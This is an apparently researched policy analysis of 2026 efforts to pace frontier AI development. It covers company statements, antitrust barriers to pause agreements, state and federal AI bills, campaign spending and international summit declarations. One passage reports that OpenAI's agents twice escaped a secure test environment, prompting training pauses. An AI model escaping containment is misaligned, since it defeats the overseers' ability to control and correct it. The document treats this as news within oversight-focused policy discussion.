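The replies came within nine hours. Musk's was first, at about 11 a.m., and Hassabis's was last, at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

| Leader | What he endorsed | What he promised to do alone |
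|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress by all frontier developers | Admit embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | The essay in general ("Dario is right") | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier" | Keep OpenAI private in 2026 while it worked on safety |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay, with details still to settle | Nothing |

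Altman had announced his decision about a share listing in an interview the day before, so he was not replying to Amodei. The decision meant temporarily giving up a large source of money, but OpenAI could develop models just as fast while private. None of the four gave a maximum speed, a starting date or a condition that would trigger a slowdown. Berkowitz writes that they "vowed to limit themselves", but the statements he quotes do not go that far.

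The companies also had political reasons to call for a slowdown. Data centres were unpopular, congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company that feared Sanders's proposal would have had reason to make such statements even if it were unconcerned about safety, though this doesn't mean the statements were insincere.

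Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. He also disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can seriously penalize a bank that ignores them, whereas an evaluator invited in by a company can at most embarrass it.

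### The challenge to slow down without waiting for government

Late that night, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

No law stops a company from slowing down alone. The usual objection, which Anthropic made in June, is that a pause by one developer would only change which developer is ahead.

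Sacks's challenge is harder to answer than that reply suggests, because he addressed two leading companies that had both just said they wanted to slow down. In the stag hunt described earlier, joint restraint is worth 3 points, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraining alone 0. If a company has one rival and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 2.4 points on average and racing 1.8, so the company should slow down first.

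The answer changes when there are more rivals. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four hold back is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 percent. If one rival racing is enough to spoil the result for everyone else, restraint is worth about 1.23 points and racing 1.41. The company therefore races, even though it prefers a joint slowdown and thinks each rival probably does too.

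A failure to slow down would therefore not prove what Sacks said it would, because companies that sincerely wanted a joint limit would keep racing, as would those that only wanted favourable rules. Sacks's test works better for measures that a company can take without falling behind, such as admitting evaluators, spending more on safety research or halting a particular training run, since companies have no good excuse for refusing these.

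### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic kept its promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reports that embedded evaluators had begun work at the company. He also credits the White House Accord with encouraging similar steps elsewhere. That seems generous, because the accord calls for outside auditors but does not mention giving them employee-level access.

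OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and also paused training for a second time in September after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, Fortune reported on September 26. Each time, the company was responding to a fault in its own models and did not wait for its rivals to do the same. It also resumed without regard to what they were doing, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

By early December, the companies had announced no joint limit on the speed of development. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if others verifiably did. He may have been rejecting only an indefinite or one-sided pause, not a short one that everyone observed. He still wanted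 to slow down, but now mainly through legislation and voluntary measures that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, regardless of justification, including agreements to limit output, meaning how much the competitors produce or what they offer for sale.

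Courts distrust such agreements because companies can profit from a delay whether or not safety was the reason for it, so a court cannot infer from their conduct that they meant well. Suppose several companies each charge $20 a month for access to an AI model, and competition would force all of them to release a better one in March. If they agree to wait until September, customers pay the same price for the older model for six more months, and the companies can spend less on competing with each other.

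A pause agreement has the same form, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead therefore thinks that a court might treat it as an output restriction and declare it illegal *per se*. Even under the rule of reason, the court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results.

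Felstead sees some chance that a court would be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from these companies. But a company's lawyers would have to consider that testing this in court could be expensive, since private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a court decided that a slowdown had reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $2 a month each, the loss would be $480 million a year, and the award for one year's losses would be $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs would have to prove the value of unreleased models, which would be difficult, but the case could still take years.

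The first such case was filed on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on behalf of all such subscribers in the country. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down, largely through the statements of September 12, and that this had made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cited the employees' letter of July. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

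Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. The plaintiffs can present this as one competitor proposing an agreement and another accepting it. But the statements were so vague that it is hard to say what the companies agreed to do, which weakens both the lawsuit and the statements' value as commitments.

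A more effective pause would be easier to challenge under antitrust law. Felstead points out that the features that would make it effective, such as firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed and show its terms.

He discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it. The evaluators or the developer then notify the other companies, which stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, because no company has promised its rivals anything. But one company's failed test would still delay another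 company's product.

### Joint research and government limits

Joint safety research is easier to defend under antitrust law because it adds to what companies know and leaves them free to compete. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that notifies the government in time pays only actual damages if it loses a case. The act does not protect agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect secrets. Two rivals could therefore develop a test for dangerous models together under the act, but it would not protect an agreement that neither will train a larger model.

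There is a grey area between the two. Companies that compare the dangers of unreleased models may reveal what they plan to sell and when, which would also help them collude. Felstead argues that real and perceived uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes that existing procedures leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The two views are compatible, because a company may be allowed to cooperate but too cautious to do so.

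The table sets out roughly how US antitrust law applies to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful, because the law protects joint petitions to government |
| Rivals do safety research together | Usually defensible under the rule of reason |
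| Rivals hire the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain |
| Rivals agree directly to pause | Possibly illegal *per se* |
| A statute orders every developer to pause | Largely free of antitrust risk |

A statute requiring a slowdown would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring with each other. Informal government support gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. The narrow waiver Amodei wanted would therefore probably need an act of Congress to be reliable.

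Formal government supervision could offer a middle option. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and oversees for national defence. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. A slowdown would be an odd use of a law meant to increase production, and the administration would have to support it.

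### Proposed exemptions and the opposition to them

The proposals differ mostly in how much they would let companies agree on. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption in July 2026 for developers that share information about threats. It would let companies warn each other about an attack or a dangerous flaw, but it would not cover an agreement on the speed of AI development. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

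Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to protect their position from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

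Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable but not conclusive. A company that wants a common limit and does not care who imposes it would ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since either could bind its rivals. The important difference is that the government would choose the limit under regulation, while under a broad exemption the companies would choose it and could set a pace that suited their finances. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

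Clearer guidance is a more modest option. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests the guidelines could describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants any mechanism for safety agreements to include conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Antitrust specialists are also divided on the question, and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether existing law was enough.

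An exemption would let companies write a contract that a court could enforce, though it would not by itself make anyone slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract with a large enough penalty for racing would work like the law described earlier, so each signer would do better to comply, provided that the others could detect a breach. The contract would not bind Chinese developers, so, as Amodei acknowledged, the size of the American lead would limit how far the signers could safely slow down. The Banks–Schiff exemption would not permit such a contract, and the administration has dismissed the broad exemption that might.

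## Why companies support or oppose binding rules

A statute binds every company within its reach at once, so it could succeed where pledges and conditional offers have not. In the prisoner's dilemma, a large enough penalty for racing leaves both sides better off, so a developer that feels trapped in a race should want such a law. Frontier developers have at times asked for one, but several have also worked to defeat or weaken bills that legislators proposed.

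### Who bears the cost

A law can burden one developer more than another, unlike in the game, where it costs both sides the same. Suppose audits and paperwork cost any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 4 percent for a company with revenue of $500 million. Legislators often exempt smaller companies for this reason, although a company just above the threshold then has to compete with exempt companies just below it. The cost also depends on what a company already does. Anthropic has outside evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has never let any in.

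A company's position in the race also affects whether it supports a rule. Suppose a law makes developers wait 60 days before using a new model in their research, and the leader finishes its model six weeks before its rival. Both must wait 60 days, so the leader keeps its six-week lead. A rival that had hoped to overtake the leader would prefer no rule. If the law covered only models above a certain capability and the rival's fell just short, the rival could use its model without waiting, and the leader would object instead.

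Open-weight developers can't monitor a published model for misuse or withdraw it, so a law that holds them responsible for what others do with it may rule out open release. American law can't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model, and companies often argue that strict rules would help China win the AI race.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta warned that it would discourage open models. Andreessen Horowitz,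 a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, campaigned against it.

Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was technically consistent with Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony, which proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models, because a company can support a national law while opposing a state one. But Congress was not close to passing such a law in 2024, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was to have no law.

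Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but leaves out the earlier bill's audits and special liability. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 without adopting that suggestion.

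New York similarly narrowed its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the result. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as three state laws that Anthropic helped pass.

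AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The large developers had mostly promised these measures already. A law of this kind requires little extra work from them and stops a rival from quietly dropping the measures, which is probably why resistance faded once the audit and liability provisions were removed.

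### The Massachusetts audits

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a stronger measure as part of an economic development bill. It would require leading developers to let independent reviewers assess their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Reviewers would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

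Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI argued that the bill's reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks, and it wanted states to copy Illinois, which requires one audit a year. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, said that inconsistency "just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart.

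The comparison is fair, and it explains why the two companies care so much about the difference. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, so a company with a lax policy can pass. A Massachusetts reviewer would judge the danger independently of that policy. OpenAI's worry about delay is less convincing, because a bad review could not stop a release. Still, a company might hesitate to launch a model just before a bad review came out.

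中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) reports that the measure covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines would reach $3 million. A damaging public report would hurt companies of this size far more than the fine would.

The measure may not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill has no AI provisions and that negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. If they don't finish by January 5, 2027, the bill will fail.

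### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state rules can ask Congress to override, or preempt, them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it because it put no federal rules in place of the state ones. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

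Later proposals offered something in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which required independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the act on September 15. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal audit mandate.

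OpenAI thus supported audits in Washington while resisting more frequent ones in Massachusetts. A single national standard saves money and reduces confusion, but Congress can set one without forbidding states to go further. The next day, more than a dozen advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for a national standard that would let states go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards.

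| Measure | For | Against, or seeking to weaken it | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted other ways to comply | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | Anthropic; OpenAI, once narrowed | Investors and an OpenAI executive, through campaign spending against its author | Law |
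| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Lobbyists for Google and Meta | Anthropic | Removed by the Senate |
| Massachusetts reviews | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | Under negotiation |

### Campaign money

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network of AI-focused super PACs, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that supports regulation.

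Sledge (2026) tracked the spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary of the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in New York and lost in June.

Putting 42 percent of the money into a single primary makes little sense as a way to win seats, but it warns other legislators that they might face the same opposition if they sponsor a similar bill. The spending also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's praise for the RAISE Act. The company can truthfully say that its president spends his own money as he likes, but that may not reassure a state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an audit bill. In a September post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*,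 Bores complained more broadly that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist had written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The spending achieved little in the general election. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it by October 26 and still had $34 million. Just 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost. Bores thought the campaign against him had mainly drawn attention to AI.

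### Amodei's plan of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei published a list of duties that he wanted Congress to impose on companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises the five parts:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
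- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

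The waiting period is the most original part. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is meant to slow the cycle in which a model that people do not yet understand helps to build a better one. Embedded evaluators could check that a company was not using the new model early. The rule would need a firm definition of "significantly more capable", because a company could otherwise avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

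Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it immediately. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A day earlier, Constantin notes, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the leap in its new Gemini model.

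Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days.

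Anthropic will wait two weeks on its own, but says it would accept two or three months if the law held its American rivals to the same wait. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition reduces what a company will commit to. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to investors' pressure to keep releasing models. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early that day, so the two-week wait evidently did not alarm investors.

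### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 29, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have required reviews of advanced models.

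*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that remained. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from June.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
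| Status | Proposed | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Republican backer | None formally | None | Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main power | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approve each advanced model before release | Set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow |

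The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan and goes beyond it in places. The regulator could cap the growth of a model's capabilities or of the resources used to develop it, and could require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months, so the main ones would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the act in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the act's biggest problem.

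### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks and the Trump administration see the companies' requests as attempts at regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to serve themselves. In the classic account of this idea, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep out new competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle later pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers had both wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. A developer can likewise be sincere about danger and still gain from a rule, so the specific rules it requests are better evidence of attempted capture than its motives, which show little either way.

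| Aim of a self-serving company | What it would ask for | What the companies asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out new rivals | Licences or costly audits for companies of every size | Altman proposed licences in 2023, for powerful models only; Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier |
| Keep its own burden light | Weak auditors, slow enforcement, no stricter state laws | OpenAI wanted yearly audits and uniform rules; a draft bill from Anthropic had all three features |
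| Avoid lawsuits | Protection for any company that complies | Amodei's plan rejects this |

There is little evidence for the first aim. A rule that exempts small companies raises costs for the leading companies but not for the start-ups competing with them. Such a rule can still favour one leading company over another, as the 60-day example showed. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would hurt Anthropic's low-priced Chinese competitors.

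There is much more evidence for the second aim, and the best of it comes from Anthropic, the company with the strongest record of supporting regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes its terms. Evaluators could have certified themselves without meeting any standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which the bill required to weigh the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of releasing it. The bill would also have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Amodei had listed in his June essay as laws Anthropic helped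 to pass.

In the same essay, Amodei had asked for the government to authorise and inspect evaluators and to have the power to block unsafe models. The draft was weaker. Hashim credits it with good provisions on security and automated AI research, and offers an explanation other than greed for its weakness: the administration had already targeted Anthropic, which wanted protection from arbitrary enforcement. A company may reasonably fear that officials would use a power to block models against their political enemies, but the draft made that power hard to use against anyone. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

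Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wanted companies that comply with regulation to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Whether Anthropic changed its mind or gave way to pressure, the plan it now publicly supports would bind it more tightly than any existing American law, contrary to what the capture theory predicts.

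In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss also warn against assuming capture too readily. They argue that critics should show that an industry pushed a rule away from the public interest, not merely that it took part in writing the rule. The October draft comes close to meeting that test, because it would have replaced state protections with a weaker federal system. It is less clear whether the narrowing of SB 1047 into SB 53 meets it. A rule that protects the leading companies from competition might even reduce the danger, since a race with fewer firms is slower and safer in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Customers would probably pay more, however.

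## What governments signed and refused at international meetings

American laws would bind American developers far more tightly than Chinese ones. An international agreement could in principle bind both, and governments have met repeatedly since 2023 to discuss what they might agree on. These meetings have produced declarations, principles and plans for further talks, but no limit on how quickly or how far a country may develop AI. Governments' decisions to sign or refuse are still informative, because the same governments considered similar texts several times while their leaders and their rivals' progress changed.

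### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they promised to study the risks together and build national policies, which they recognised might differ. They did not define a dangerous model or promise to stop one, and they assigned the developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

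A smaller group went further the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as recognising that governments and companies need to work together on testing. China was not on the list, but the ten countries were the United States and its close partners, so its absence may have more to do with who was invited than with any refusal by China.

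The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced two main texts besides the company pledge described earlier. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The ministers made the most specific promise of any AI summit, which was to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities pose a severe risk without adequate safeguards, for example by helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign.

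The list of countries in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) omits China, but it also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had both signed at Bletchley. Ireland had no apparent lead in frontier AI to protect, so China's absence is weak evidence that a leading power backed away as the promises became more specific. The countries that signed gave up nothing, because the governments did not produce the thresholds in time for the next summit.

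France moved the subject away from safety when it held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-host. The final statement covers only civil uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Its signers called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and opposed market concentration. Their most concrete result was an observatory to track AI's energy use. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada also favours open AI models that comply with national rules. This preference suited France and China, whose leading developers publish open weights, better than the United States, whose leading developers mostly do not.

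China signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed on the day. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, so a few probably signed later.

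The American government did not immediately explain its refusal, Reuters reported, but Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit left little doubt about the reasons. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that the United States led in AI and planned to keep its lead, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised the EU's rules on online platforms and privacy as burdens on American companies, and warned governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states. He was objecting to a way of governing AI and hardly to anything in the Paris text, which would not have restricted any American company.

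Britain gave nearly the opposite reasons. A government spokesperson told reporters that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The government later said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Read literally, this means Britain refused because the text was too weak. That explanation is hard to weigh, since a government that wanted stronger wording could have signed and asked for more, and refusing alongside Washington had obvious diplomatic advantages.

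Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, in February 2026. Its seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and trusted systems, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. Press reports often say 88 countries signed, but India's IT minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). EnterpriseAM later gave 89 countries and two organisations, which matches the total of 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

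Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign the New Delhi Declaration because it created no body with authority over anyone and stressed respect for national sovereignty. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration came out on Saturday evening, a day later than expected.

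| Summit | Strongest commitment | Who signed | Leading powers that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Study frontier risks together and build national policies | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand in 2024 | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Develop shared thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, 2025 | Track AI's energy use and continue a global dialogue | 58 countries at first, later 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | United States |
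| New Delhi, 2026 | Follow voluntary principles on access, growth and trust | 86 countries at first, later 89, plus two organisations | None |

Of the two texts that both powers signed, one expresses general concern and the other general hope. China did not sign the Seoul text, the only one that included a task that might have led to a limit.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea run a series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The conferences are a better test of how rivalry affects states' willingness to accept commitments than the AI summits are, because their subject stayed the same from one meeting to the next and military advantage is what states most fear losing to each other.

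At the first conference, in The Hague in February 2023, countries including the United States and China endorsed a text pledging appropriate safeguards and human oversight for military AI. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) counted 60 countries, although *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, says only that there were more than 50. Endorsing the text meant little; the Government of the Netherlands' list describes the endorsers as countries that "underline the need" to put responsible use higher on the political agenda.

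The second conference, held in Seoul in September 2024, went further than the first. Its "blueprint for action" included a promise to keep humans in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The South Korean foreign ministry said 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed the blueprint, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China sent a delegation and took part in a ministerial discussion, but declined to endorse the blueprint. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

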